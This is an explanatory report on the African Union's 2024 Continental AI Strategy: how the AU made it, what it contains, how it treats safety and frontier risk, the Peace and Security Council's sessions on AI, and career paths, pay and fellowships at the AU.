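# Policy careers around the African Union's Continental AI Strategy

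## What the Strategy is and who has to carry it out

The *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) is a policy of the African Union (AU), the organisation of 55 African states headquartered in Addis Ababa. It sets out what governments, regional bodies and the AU's own institutions should do about AI up to 2030, and it puts economic and social development first. The AU's Executive Council, a body of ministers, endorsed it in Accra, Ghana, at a session on 18–19 July 2024. The Strategy fills some sixty pages and proposes dozens of actions, most of them without a budget, a date or a named office. Anyone hoping to work on AI policy in Africa therefore needs to know how the AU turns such a text into tasks and who has to carry them out.

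### How the AU makes AI policy

The Assembly of heads of state and government sets the Union's common policies. The Executive Council, which ranks below it, consists of foreign ministers and other ministers the states designate (African Union, 2026). The Council also prepares the Assembly's meetings (Ethiopian News Agency [ENA], *AU Executive Council Convenes in Addis Ababa to Shape Continental Strategy*, 2026).

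Most AI policy belongs with the African Union's Executive Council, and the heads of state want it to stay there. In February 2026, their Assembly limited its own agenda to three strategic issues per summit and delegated technical matters to the Executive Council (African Union, *Decisions, Declarations and Resolutions*, 2026). The Council can pass these matters down to the Permanent Representatives' Committee, which is made up of the states' ambassadors in Addis Ababa. Proposals come up through Specialized Technical Committees, where the ministers for a given subject meet. The relevant committee for AI is the one for communication and ICT.

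Two other bodies do the daily work. The AU Commission, the secretariat in Addis Ababa, drafts policy and coordinates its execution. AUDA-NEPAD is the AU's development agency, based in Midrand near Johannesburg. A sponsored article, African Business' *AU Assembly endorses AUDA‑NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026), describes the agency's mandate as driving implementation in areas such as agriculture, health, industrialisation and infrastructure. The article does not list AI among these areas, although AUDA-NEPAD works on it.

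Then there are the regional economic communities, such as ECOWAS in West Africa and SADC in southern Africa, each with its own secretariat. How they and the Commission will divide the work is still undecided. In February 2026, the Assembly urged the Commission to finish its consultations on a division of labour so that the heads of state can adopt one in January 2027.

### From a working group to a published text

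The Strategy took five years to produce, and most of the drafting happened in the last few months. In 2019 the ICT ministers, meeting in Sharm El Sheikh, asked member states to set up a working group on AI to study a common African stance, a continent-wide capacity-building framework and an AI think tank. In November 2023 the ministers approved a conceptual framework listing the elements of a continental strategy. The Executive Council endorsed the framework in February 2024 and told the Commission to speed up work on the full text.

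That instruction probably came with no funding. At the same session, the Council issued the African Union's *Decision on the Reports of the Specialized Technical Committees* (2024), which stresses that the decisions that follow should have no financial, legal or structural implications for the AU, and recalls a moratorium on new structures. The AI framework came from one of those committees, so the condition very likely covered it.

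The Commission held online consultations in April 2024 on four topics: benefits, risks and ethics, capabilities, and cooperation. By 9 May it had a version ready for validation, the African Union's *Draft Continental AI Strategy* (2024). Its contents page lists an "Implementation Plan" and a "Summary of Actions and Outcomes". In the final text, the AU dropped both headings and instead asked the Commission to write a five-year implementation plan later. Little can have been lost, since the draft's plan, timeframe, summary and monitoring arrangements all start on one page. But the final chapter on monitoring still refers to "this Strategy and Implementation Plan", as if the two were one document.

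More than 130 ministers and experts met online from 11 to 13 June 2024 and unanimously endorsed the Strategy, according to the African Union's press release *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). They also gave the AU a mandate to organise a continental AI summit. The Executive Council approved the Strategy on 18 July, according to Amani Abou-Zeid, then the AU commissioner responsible for digital policy, in an interview the next day reported in CGTN's *African Union approves AI strategy, digital compact to boost continent's advancement* (2024). The public announcement came on 9 August, according to RegTech Africa, a trade publication.

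### What is in it

The executive summary lists five focus areas and the main body lists six, because the body gives governance its own heading and chapter while the summary includes it among the risks to address. Both list the same fifteen action areas, which can be grouped by purpose as follows.

| Purpose | Action areas |
|---|---|
| Governance | 1. AI governance systems and regulation, regional and national |
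| Use of AI | 2. Public sector; 3. Priority sectors such as agriculture, health and education; 4. Private sector; 5. Start-ups |
| Capabilities | 6. Data and computing; 7. Information integrity and media literacy; 8. Skills and talent; 9. Research and innovation |
| Risk | 10. Ethical principles; 11. Technical standards for safety and security |
| Investment | 12. Public and private investment |
| Cooperation | 13. Within Africa; 14. In global AI governance; 15. Partnerships with other regions |

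Eight of the fifteen concern adopting AI or building the means to use it. Two directly concern risk, or three if governance is included. The mission statement follows the same order. It aims first to harness AI for "accelerating social and economic transformation", then to minimise its risks, and then to build capabilities. The vision is for responsible, African-centred AI to be central to inclusive growth and for the continent to become a key player in AI globally.

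Under "Local First", the first guiding principle, AI in Africa should address African problems before anything else, with examples including healthcare delivery, food security, clean energy, climate change and water management. The growth of local talent is "paramount". Development-first is therefore a claim about whose problems AI should solve and who should build the systems, as well as a preference for growth over caution. A ministry adviser working from this text would spend more time on crop-disease tools, open data and public procurement than on the behaviour of the most advanced models.

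The Strategy's economic case is thin. It cites a PwC estimate that Africa stands to gain as much as $1.5 trillion from AI, which it equates with 6 per cent of the continent's GDP. But it later puts the combined GDP of the African free-trade area at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is 44 per cent of that, so the figures are inconsistent. A second estimate, of $110 billion to $220 billion a year from generative AI, rests on the assumption that Africa captures 5 per cent of a global gain calculated by McKinsey. The Strategy gives no reason for the 5 per cent, and says on the same page that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa "is lacking". These problems don't make the priorities wrong, but an official defending an AI budget to a finance ministry would need better numbers.

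### Whether it binds anyone

The Strategy reads as guidance, and the AU used that word for it in the June 2024 press release. Its implementation chapter contains no ratification procedure, no reporting deadline for governments and no penalty. By contrast, the Malabo Convention, an AU treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection that the Strategy cites as part of its policy background, needed ratification by individual states. The AU adopted it in 2014, but it entered into force only in June 2023. The Strategy needs no ratification, but it also creates no comparable obligations to enforce.

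It is harder to say whether the Council's endorsement creates some weaker duty under AU law, because the AU is still working out how to categorise the decisions of its policy organs. In February 2026 the Assembly told the ambassadors' committee to finish its study of that question. In practice, implementation relies on one sentence of the Strategy, which gives member states the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for domestication, the AU's word for turning a continental policy into national strategies, laws or budgets. The Strategy itself sets out no consequences for a government that does nothing.

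Separate requests go to the different parties:

- The Commission is to write the implementation plan, commission African-led research on AI's risks, find new ways of financing AI and take stock of the continent's research centres.
- Member states are to adopt national AI strategies, build and keep a pool of AI talent, declare AI a national priority and design regulation.
- Companies and development partners are to help with money, datasets, computing power and skills.

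The Strategy acknowledges that the AU is not fully ready to carry out its own share of the work. It calls for building internal capacity at all levels, "especially at the AU", and for dedicated training for staff there and in the regional communities.

### The timetable against events

The schedule runs from 2025 to 2030, after a preparatory year in 2024. Phase 1, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training, along with an AI advisory board and centres of excellence. A mid-term review follows in 2027. Phase 2 starts in 2028 with "core projects", which leaves three years for what most people would recognise as implementation. The OECD.AI Policy Navigator's entry *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), updated in May 2026, still gives the period as 2025–2030, so the AU does not appear to have moved these dates.

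Phase 1 ends in December 2026, and much of its visible output has been meetings. In May 2025, participants from more than 40 African countries, including heads of state and ministers, attended a High-Level Policy Dialogue during a technology fair in Ethiopia. The African Union presented the event in a press release as building on the Strategy. That autumn South Africa, which held the G20 presidency that year, convened an AI for Africa Conference in Cape Town. In February 2026 the Assembly decided to make the conference annual.

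The Assembly also took note of the Commission's progress on AI policy frameworks, without naming any. It then asked the Commission to develop an "Africa AI and Digital Public Infrastructure Implementation Roadmap" covering skills, data governance, computing infrastructure and priority uses in the public interest, "with appropriate safeguards", but set no deadline. The request came more than a year into the phase meant to lay the groundwork, so the heads of state evidently did not think any existing plan was enough.

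The AU's theme for 2027, the year of the review, will be the single African air transport market and "New Technologies for Continental Integration". The decision behind the theme deals mostly with aviation and directs the Commission to seek help with the roadmap from the civil aviation authorities, so the theme may be less promising for AI than it sounds.

### The missing plan and the money

The five-year implementation plan would be the most useful document for a job-seeker, because it should assign tasks to offices. The AU does not appear to have published one, although an undated article, EU-Africa Chamber's *African Union Champions Artificial Intelligence (AI) for Africa’s Socioeconomic Transformation*, describes the AU as already supporting member states through such a plan. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has published a separate roadmap, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption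 of AI for Africa* (2025), which relates the Strategy to the agency's own mission and is easy to mistake for the Commission's plan.

Money is the tighter constraint. In 2015 member states committed themselves to paying 75 per cent of the AU's programme budget. They pay 24 per cent, according to the Assembly's February 2026 decisions, so any AI programme has to compete for limited member-state funding or find an outside funder. That same week, the Executive Council decided that the AU will fill vacant posts and take on additional spending gradually, and only where approved funds are available (African Union, *Decisions*, 2026).

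The Continental AI Strategy calls for AI development in Africa to rely mainly on African governments and companies, for the sake of "sovereign AI capabilities". It proposes a financing strategy, two forums on paying for responsible AI, and an African Fund for AI that would draw on development banks, private investors and philanthropy. The fund seems to remain a proposal, and the heads of state did not mention it in their February 2026 decisions on AI. The one large sum in those decisions comes from the United Arab Emirates, which had announced a $1 billion "AI for development initiative" at the Johannesburg G20 summit in November 2025. The Assembly encouraged states, the Commission and the regional communities to work with the Emirates so that the money serves national priorities. It gave the AU no control over the spending, and the arrangement falls short of the self-reliance that the Strategy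 describes.

### The AU Champion for AI

The AU often asks a head of state or government to act as "champion" for a cause. It chose Abiy Ahmed, Ethiopia's prime minister, as its champion for AI. ENA's *PM Abiy Appointed AU Champion for AI and Digital Health* (2026) reported the appointment on 23 April 2026, but the Assembly had endorsed his nomination in February.

Abiy's full title is Champion for Artificial Intelligence and Digital Health. His endorsement is a single line in a decision about Africa CDC, the AU's public health agency, and the decision gives him no duties, staff or budget. By contrast, when the Assembly appointed a champion for humanitarian response at the same summit, it spelled out what he should advocate and ordered the Commission to give him technical and logistical support and report back regularly.

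In its message to Abiy, quoted by iAfrica, the AU referred to his "continued advocacy for strategic autonomy and technological empowerment". His role is probably one of advocacy. On the day of the announcement he met Jean Kaseya, the head of Africa CDC, and afterwards promised to share Ethiopia's AI experience with other countries, according to ENA's *Prime Minister Abiy Pledges Ethiopia’s Commitment to Sharing AI Experience Across Africa* (2026). A month later, Horn Review's *Artificial Intelligence, Data Sovereignty and the African Union* questioned whether the AU has the institutions to turn such leadership into binding and durable policy. The February decision does not provide them. If the role does produce work, it will most likely be at Africa CDC and in the Ethiopian government, since neither the Commission's digital staff nor AUDA-NEPAD was instructed to support it.

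## How much weight the Strategy gives to safety

The AU put AI's benefits first in the Strategy's mission statement, and safety seems to get much less weight, judging by a quick count. Technical standards for safety and security are one of fifteen action areas. The section on them (2.4.4.2) fills just under two of about sixty pages, roughly as much as the section on AI in education.

That count understates the Strategy's attention to risk, which also appears in other sections. The action areas on governance and ethical principles should count, as should the one on information integrity, since much of it concerns disinformation, hate speech and the loss of privacy. This brings the total to four of the fifteen areas. The passages on governance, information integrity and risk fill about nine pages, close to the space given to AI's benefits. Two of the seven requests to the AU Commission also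 concern risk. One is for African-led research on it, and the other is for a safety conference and an expert group.

The Strategy therefore gives a fair share of its text to risk as a whole, but very little to frontier AI safety, which is work on severe risks from the most capable systems, such as loss of human control or help with mass-casualty weapons.

Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, reached a similar view after comparing the Strategy with thirteen national ones. They rated the AU "high" on development and "medium-high" on safety, ahead of seven of the thirteen countries. But their safety rating measures how prominent ethics, governance and risk management are, so a strategy can score well without mentioning loss of control. They found that longer-term dangers, including the concentration of AI-enabled power and systems with goals at odds with human welfare,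 were peripheral. The ratings are their own judgements, though the Strategy's text supports them on this point.

### What the AU means by safety

Section 2.4.4.2 bases its definition of a safe and secure system on computer security. Such a system keeps intruders out, leaks no data, and has any breaches found, fixed and isolated quickly. The definition does not cover a system that does harm without an intruder.

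The AU then lists digital, political and physical threats, which it took from *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*. That paper is an annex to *Frontier AI*, the UK government's discussion paper for the first AI Safety Summit, held in Britain in 2023. The digital threats include cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse images. The political ones come from fake media that erode trust in government, and the physical ones from AI built into critical infrastructure.

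The AU added gender-based violence and illegal surveillance to the digital threats, and it added military systems, which the British assessment had excluded. It left out "weapon instruction", the use of generative AI to assemble knowledge for attacks, including chemical, biological and radiological ones. The omission may have been an accident, because the AU's wording follows the annex's summary, and weapons appear only further down.

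The borrowed British assessment was also deliberately limited to the period up to 2025, so the AU based a plan for 2025–2030 on a forecast that ended in the plan's first year.

An earlier section, 1.4.2, sorts the main risks into four groups:

- **Environmental:** energy use, water for cooling data centres, and electronic waste.
- **System-level:** bias and discrimination, and breaches of privacy.
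- **Structural:** gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI, and intellectual property.
- **African values:** threats to social cohesion, democracy, human rights and indigenous knowledge.

None of the four includes loss of human control, help with mass-casualty weapons, or AI systems that carry out cyberattacks by themselves. Autonomous weapons are missing too, although section 2.4.4.2 mentions them.

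The word "existential" occurs once in the Strategy, in section 2.4.6.3 on global governance. There the AU recommends that the Commission lead Africa's participation in debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI". The Strategy doesn't define these risks, and the actions listed under the recommendation are diplomatic: a coordination mechanism, training for delegates, workshops to agree common positions, and a portal of upcoming events.

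A few other passages come close to the subject. The AU wants fellowships and research chairs for work on AI's long-term risks to African societies. It asks governments to regulate "advanced and complex AI Systems", and it supports red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its faults. The most specific passage about a system going wrong by itself concerns conflict prediction. If an AI system wrongly forecasts an attack, one side may strengthen its defences and the other may respond in kind, which may start a real escalation.

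The AU says little about how to address even the risks it covers. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute points out that the AU endorses transparent AI systems but gives few details on how to achieve them. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) welcomes the Strategy as a big step forward, but says it contains little on technical measures such as tools for detecting misinformation.

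### Which of the promised bodies exist

The AU proposed three safety bodies and one regular event. As of late 2026, only the expert group on AI, peace and security, now called the Advisory Group, clearly exists. The AU's Peace and Security Council had asked for such a group in June 2024, a month before the Executive Council endorsed the Strategy, so the AU would probably have created it even without the Strategy.

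The Strategy's centre of excellence on AI safety and security, due by the end of 2026, would analyse risks to the digital space, political systems, democratic institutions and critical infrastructure. In August 2025 Segun and colleagues wrote that Africa still had no dedicated research and policy centre on AI safety. The AU has since started to consider a separate centre for AI in general.

The Annual Conference on AI Safety and Security in Africa also seems not to have started. Segun and colleagues were still recommending one in 2025, as a permanent forum with an initial mandate of at least ten years. They wanted it to publish a yearly incident report and negotiate jointly with technology companies. The AI for Africa Conference, now annual, could take on some of this work, but it did not begin as a safety meeting.

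On paper, the regional AI Ethics Board is the strongest of the four. Research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" with a significant potential impact on African societies would apply to it for review, so it could scrutinize a system before it exists, which few of the Strategy's other provisions allow. However, the board still appears to be a proposal, and the AU set no threshold for "large-scale" and no penalty for skipping the review. The companies that train the largest models are outside Africa and would have little reason to apply, so the board would mostly review projects from African universities and start-ups.

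### The Peace and Security Council's sessions on AI

The Peace and Security Council decides on conflict and security, and has probably done more on AI risk since 2024 than any other AU organ. It held its first session on AI on 13 June 2024, the day the ICT ministers finished their meeting on the Strategy.

The African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2024) from that session lists nine tasks for the Commission. Five are mainly about using more AI in peace processes, against disinformation, in cyber defence, in early warning of conflicts, and in education and business opportunities for women and young people. The others include frameworks for overseeing military AI and a comprehensive study of AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development.

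The Peace and Security Council also asked for three things outside that list:

- The Advisory Group, along with options for governing AI across the continent and a report every six months.
- A Common African Position on AI, meaning an agreed stance for international negotiations. The Council wanted it quickly because a UN summit was approaching.
- A separate common position on how the laws of war apply to AI in armed conflict, to be drafted by the AU's special rapporteur on international law and cyberspace.

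In March 2025 the Council returned to AI, this time at ministerial level. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, the chairperson of the AU Commission, reported that the Advisory Group had held its first meeting that month, nine months after the Council asked for it. The dangers he named in *Statement of H.E. Mahmoud Ali Youssouf, Chairperson of the Commission* (Youssouf, 2025) were terrorism, disinformation, cyberattacks and autonomous weapons. He was more enthusiastic about AI as a security tool, and recommended AI surveillance for tracking terrorists' movements and finances. Segun and colleagues regard such tools as a risk in themselves where governments have a poor record of tolerating opposition. One of their examples is the Ugandan police, who credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects.

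By the third session, on 16 April 2026, the Commission had made progress on a policy brief but had not finished the study or the Common African Position, both of which the Council had first requested 22 months earlier. In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), the ministers told the Commission to speed up both. They also directed it to "explore" an African Centre of Excellence on Artificial Intelligence, which would do research, coordinate policy, train officials and help bring AI into the AU's peace and security work. In this instruction, the ministers did not mention the safety centre proposed in the Strategy, and they used weaker wording than for the African Fund for AI, which the Commission is to "expedite".

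The ministers expressed concern about cybercrime, disinformation, privacy violations, violence aided by technology, and the use of AI as a weapon. They called for rules in line with humanitarian law and "meaningful human control". They did not mention loss of control over advanced systems.

Solomon Ayele Dersso and Previne Habu of Amani Africa, a research organisation in Addis Ababa that follows the Council, see the April session as the start of a shift. Dersso and Habu (2026), in *From Optimism to AI Realism*, describe the Council's first session as "techno-optimism". They find the third more realistic, since the ministers paid attention to Africa's dependence on foreign technology and to its weak position in global rule-making. They still see several gaps:

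- The Council should look harder at autonomous weapons, drone warfare and algorithms that select targets.
- It has yet to examine the energy and water needs of data centres.
- It should consider what automation could do to jobs and social stability on a continent with many unemployed young people.
- It needs a fuller human rights framework that covers facial recognition and other tools of digital repression.
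- Several parts of the AU are working on AI separately, which risks fragmented policy.

The shift looks smaller in the communiqués themselves. In 2024 the Council had already asked for oversight of military AI and respect for human rights law. In 2026 it still wanted more AI in the security system, including predictive analytics in the Continental Early Warning System, the AU's mechanism for spotting conflicts before they break out. The Strategy itself says that a wrong forecast in this use could cause an escalation. The ministers asked for "due consideration to ethical governance and capacity constraints", but set no test of accuracy. The clearer change is in the emphasis on sovereignty. The 2026 text includes demands for technology transfer, disclosure of source code and control over data.

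AI has stayed on the security agenda since then. Around the start of November 2026, the AU called on countries to include AI-driven threats and online abuse in their plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead, 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women...*). Days later, the Council met its European Union counterpart in Addis Ababa, and allAfrica (2026) listed AI governance among the meeting's four priorities.

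### Whether frontier risks deserve African attention

Writers on African AI policy disagree about whether governments should go beyond the harms that the AU already emphasises. BusinessDay, a Nigerian newspaper, published a typical argument for staying close to home. On this view, AI safety in Africa should centre on social and economic safety, which means protecting vulnerable communities from marginalisation and workers from losing their jobs. The full case for this priority has three premises:

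1. AI harms Africans now, through exclusion, bias and missing infrastructure.
2. Companies abroad build the most advanced systems, so African governments have little influence over them.
3. Money, staff and computing power are scarce, so work on remote dangers takes resources from urgent needs.

On the other side, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023), in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, start from the concern that ever more computing power and data will produce highly capable AI whose goals conflict with human values. They ask what countries of the Global South can contribute to governing such a danger. Iluobe and Selvan add arguments about testing and rule-making. Together these make a case for African capacity to judge advanced systems:

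1. A severe failure or misuse of such a system could reach Africa whoever built it.
2. Safety tests designed elsewhere do not transfer reliably to African languages, infrastructure and institutions.
3. A few states and companies are setting the rules now, and those rules will be hard to change later.

Both sides accept that AI already does harm in Africa, but the evidence varies in quality. Segun and colleagues report that OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts that a self-described youth organisation had used to try to influence Ghana's presidential election, a case that rests on OpenAI's own investigation. They also write that AI-altered audio inflamed ethnic tensions during Kenya's 2022 election, and Iluobe and Selvan repeat the example. But the cited source is a BBC article whose title is about misinformation on academic qualifications, which is weak support for a claim about AI. Their evidence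 on content moderation is better. Meta's algorithm wrongly flagged posts in the Middle East and North Africa 77 per cent of the time in 2020, and its systems failed to catch hate speech in Ethiopia during the Tigray war.

Advanced systems can also affect countries that didn't build them. Segun and colleagues note that AI coding tools can find weaknesses in poorly defended government websites, and that extremist groups can use openly available models for propaganda. These are examples of misuse. Their paper covers loss of control in less depth, even though they include existential risk in their definition of AI safety. The subsection with "loss of control" in its heading deals with drones, private military contractors and terrorists. For now, the case that misaligned AI threatens Africa rests on general arguments about a global catastrophe, and African evidence adds little to it.

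Work on frontier AI safety offers the least influence. Africa hosts less than 1 per cent of the world's supercomputers, and Segun and colleagues concede that this makes it difficult for African groups to run complex automated tests of frontier models. Their proposed African AI Safety Institute would test locally developed models first and try to secure the computing power to test frontier ones. However, a government can use its position as a buyer without running such tests itself. Participants at a roundtable summarised in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* discussed African safety institutes and procurement rules with safety benchmarks, human oversight and alternatives to a single supplier. A ministry could adopt those rules with a small team and some outside advice.

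The scarcity argument holds that safety can wait until basic needs are met. Iluobe and Selvan cite the Nigerian businessman Tony Elumelu, who has argued that Africa should not even discuss AI while people lack electricity. Taken literally, his objection applies to AI programmes in farming and health as much as to safety work. Iluobe and Selvan reply that many of the risks are already present, and that technology companies have helped to make safety and opportunity seem incompatible. The first reply works for disinformation, surveillance and job losses, which people who make the scarcity argument already want to address, but it does not show that officials should spend time on loss of control.

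Some safety work also helps with everyday regulation. Segun and colleagues want benchmarks in more than 25 African languages, mainly to support early warning of fake content and manipulation. A team that can test a model for bias in Hausa or Amharic could also check whether the model still refuses dangerous requests in those languages. Research on loss of control overlaps much less with everyday regulation. An African government that wanted to act on that risk soon would mostly have to work through diplomacy, which is also the context in which the AU makes its one reference to existential risks.

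## Posts at the AU Commission, its agencies and the regional communities

Few people at the AU seem to work on AI full time. Most of those who shape its AI policy are digital officers, security staff or outside experts with other duties, as the team behind the Strategy shows.

### Who wrote the Strategy

The Strategy's acknowledgements list about fifty people. Four of them led the work from the Commission's Infrastructure and Energy department: the commissioner, Amani Abou-Zeid; the director, Kamugisha Kazaura; Waleed Hamdi, head of the Information Society Division; and Souhila Amazouz, a senior digital policy officer, who coordinated the AU's technical team. Amazouz's post is the most useful one for a job-seeker to study because it is a staff job, unlike the commissioner's elected office, and she had to get dozens of institutions to agree on one text.

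The other contributors came from a wide range of institutions. The AU did not record who wrote which passage, so the last column is an inference from their employers.

| Where they worked | People | What they probably contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Other Commission departments and offices | 5 | Expertise in trade, communication, science and education, and peace and security |
| AUDA-NEPAD and other AU bodies | 11 | Experience of running programmes, and views on human rights, policing, terrorism and telecoms |
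| Five regional communities (ECOWAS, ECCAS, EAC, COMESA, SADC) | 6 | The regions' priorities |
| The AU Working Group on AI | 11 | The positions of member states |
| UNESCO, the UN Economic Commission for Africa, the African Development Bank and Smart Africa | 9 | Technical advice, for which the AU thanked UNESCO by name |
| No employer listed | 3 | Independent research and legal expertise |

One of the three without a listed employer is Rachel Adams, who co-wrote *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. The list may be incomplete. The AU did not name Chinasa Okolo, then a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, but the Africa Center for Strategic Studies (2025) describes her as a consulting expert to the Strategy. Okolo also helped draft Nigeria's national strategy and contributed to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, so a researcher can work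 on both African policy and frontier AI safety.

The Working Group on AI dates from 2019, is made up of member states and pan-African organisations, and still takes new members. MISA's *Top Zimbabwe media campaigner appointed to AU Working Group on AI* (2025) reported the appointment of Tabani Moyo, who runs the Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), a press freedom organisation. Moyo credited his appointment to the institute's ties with the AU Commission, SADC and UNESCO, and to a "cordial working relationship" with Zimbabwe's ICT ministry. He had also sat on an international committee that wrote a charter on AI and journalism. His case suggests that someone from civil society can join, but probably needs good relations with a government.

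### Who handles AI now

The Infrastructure and Energy department still has the main responsibility. Its commissioner, now Lerato Mataboge, is in charge of technology, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence and its impact on peace, security and governance* (2025). But at least two other Commission departments work on AI. Political Affairs, Peace and Security runs the Advisory Group. The science and education department has its own policy staff, including Mahlet Teshome Kabede, the principal policy officer for science and technology. At a conference in Kigali in spring 2026, Kabede argued that AI can speed up East Africa's development if it fits the region's "priorities, values, and people", allAfrica reported.

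Outside the Commission, AUDA-NEPAD has its own advisory panel, the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). The Commission's chairperson appointed the first ten members in 2016. Today the panel has a chair and nine members, nearly all of them senior academics, many from medicine, agriculture or engineering. AUDA-NEPAD published the panel's AI roadmap in February 2025 and credited a four-person secretariat and 27 researchers. The researchers came from universities, start-ups, a law firm and UN bodies, and some were much earlier in their careers than the panel's professors. For someone with technical or legal expertise, contributing to a report like this is a more realistic goal than a seat on the panel.

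The roadmap is meant to complement the Strategy, but no name appears in both lists of contributors. Even the three AUDA-NEPAD staff who worked on the Strategy are not listed in the roadmap. Okolo is the only person known to have had a part in both.

The proposals overlap as well. The roadmap includes an "AU AI Investment Fund" and an "AI Governance Advisory Council", while the Strategy has an African Fund for AI and an AI advisory board. In March 2025, Amani Africa had already reported concerns about whether the AU's AI policies were coherent with each other. Fifteen months later, Dersso and Habu called for one AI governance framework for the whole AU, based on its existing human rights, data protection and cybersecurity law.

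Fragmentation gives outsiders more places to apply but makes the jobs harder. A policy officer in one department can spend months on a proposal that another part of the AU has already made, with no clear rule for which version takes precedence.

### The Advisory Group as a role

A seat on the Advisory Group is the AU's most prominent AI role for outsiders. The Political Affairs, Peace and Security department issued the group's terms of reference in February 2025. Members serve four-year terms, which the Commission can renew, according to the African Union's *AU Advisory Group on AI*. The Peace and Security Council's secretariat supports the group, so members should not need their own office.

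According to Trust Radio's *Samson Itodo Appointed to African Union Advisory Group on AI*, the group has nine members. Probably only five of these seats are open to independent experts. According to Amani Africa, the first meeting brought together experts from Africa's five regions, two Commission departments, the UN's technology office and the co-chair of a network of think tanks, which adds up to nine if each region and institution has one seat.

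The members work on the study, governance options and six-monthly reports that the Peace and Security Council asked for. They also suggest uses of AI in elections and post-conflict reconstruction, and give guidance on data protection. According to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they met in Nairobi in December 2025 to plan further work, including the Common African Position on AI.

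Samson Itodo, who chairs the group, is a lawyer rather than a technologist. He is Nigerian, has a master's degree in public policy from Oxford, and is the executive director of Yiaga Africa, a pro-democracy organisation. He is best known for #NotTooYoungToRun, a campaign that lowered the minimum age for elected office in Nigeria. He also sits on the boards of the Kofi Annan Foundation and International IDEA, an intergovernmental body that supports democracy. He was already leading Yiaga Africa when he was appointed, and the role of chair is evidently part-time.

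Neither the AU's public description of the group nor the Nigerian reports of Itodo's appointment explain how members are chosen. TheCable's *Samson Itodo appointed to AU advisory group on AI* adds only that the group works under Bankole Adeoye, the commissioner for political affairs, peace and security. The first term runs to about March 2029, so a newcomer would do better to build a reputation in elections, security or data protection than to wait for an advertised vacancy.

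### Recruitment, contracts and pay

The AU advertises staff posts on its careers site. Professional grades begin with P and rise with seniority, while support posts have codes such as GSA5. "Regular" contracts are for posts in the AU's permanent structure, and fixed-term contracts are usually for project posts.

The African Union Commission's *Note Verbale* (2025), a diplomatic note to member states, listed thirteen vacancies at P2 or above, nine of them fixed-term. Only one of the posts at headquarters in Addis Ababa was regular, a P5 head of division. None of the thirteen concerned AI or digital policy. The note also listed an internship programme across several departments, open until the end of the year.

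Two notices for other policy jobs, a P2 post from October 2025 and a P3 post from September 2026, give an idea of what an AI policy officer might earn.

| | P2, climate early warning | P3, education and skills |
|---|---|---|
| With a master's degree | 2 years' experience | 7 years' experience |
| With a bachelor's degree | 5 years' experience | 10 years' experience |
| Annual pay, international recruit | $85,212 | $96,921 |
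| Annual pay, local recruit | $66,752 | $78,641 |
| Contract | 1 year, renewable | 11 months, renewable |

The African Union's *Program Officer* (2026), the notice for the P3 post, lists the higher figure for local recruits. This is almost certainly a mistake, because it would pay an international P3 officer less than an international P2 officer, and the table corrects it. The amounts include all allowances.

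Candidates have to act fast. The same notice opened on 1 September and closed on 15 September. Applicants needed an African passport and had to use the AU's own CV template. They also had to be proficient in Arabic, English, French, Kiswahili, Portuguese or Spanish, and proficiency in a second was an advantage.

Nationality matters too. The AU encourages applications from 24 "least represented" countries, including Algeria, Egypt, Morocco and the Democratic Republic of Congo, and five "under-represented" ones, including South Africa and Tunisia, which together make up more than half of the member states. Under a 2018 Executive Council decision, if nobody from these countries applies for a post, the Commission must ask their governments to propose qualified candidates and appoint from this group. Citizens of Kenya, Nigeria, Ghana, Rwanda and Ethiopia don't get this help because their countries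 are not on the list. A Tunisian or Angolan applicant can ask their foreign ministry about vacancies, since the Commission sends its lists there.

Vacancies that name AI are rare. The clearest recent example, DevelopmentAid's *Consultant for Information Technology System for the 100M MSME Initiative* (2025), advertised a technical consultancy rather than a policy job, covering AI and language processing for an AU small-business programme. Most of the relevant work has titles such as digital policy, science and technology, or infrastructure, so a search for "artificial intelligence" on the careers site would miss it. In July 2026, for example, AUDA-NEPAD's *Programme Officer Infrastructure and Digitalisation* offered a mid-level post in Johannesburg, planning and monitoring digital projects and dealing with member states and regional communities.

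### The AU Digital and Innovation Fellowship

The AU's fellowship for young technologists has lower formal entry requirements than a P2 post. Fellows spend twelve months at an AU institution, working with its staff on digital tools. The AU launched the programme in 2021. The German development ministry funds it through the development agency GIZ, and the German non-profit enpact runs it.

A fellow receives €2,500 a month, up to €800 for equipment and €500 for training, according to enpact's *AU Digital & Innovation Fellowship Program*. The stipend totals €30,000 over the year, well under half of what an international P2 officer earns. The fellowship also includes two training camps in Addis Ababa and a trip to Germany.

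Fellowship applicants must be citizens of an AU member state, live in Africa, be under 35, hold a bachelor's degree or its equivalent, and be free to move to Addis Ababa. enpact's *Digital Product & Programme Systems Fellow*, one of the 2026 role descriptions, requires Arabic, French, Portuguese, Spanish or Swahili and treats English only as a strong asset, although applicants must apply in English. Read literally, this rule excludes Ghanaians and Nigerians whose only AU language is English, though the AU chose fellows from both countries. The role also called for three to five years of experience, so the fellowship is not really for new graduates.

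The African Union received 3,021 applications for the twelve fellowships that began in April 2026 (African Union, 2026), so about one applicant in 250 succeeded. The fellows came from 11 countries.

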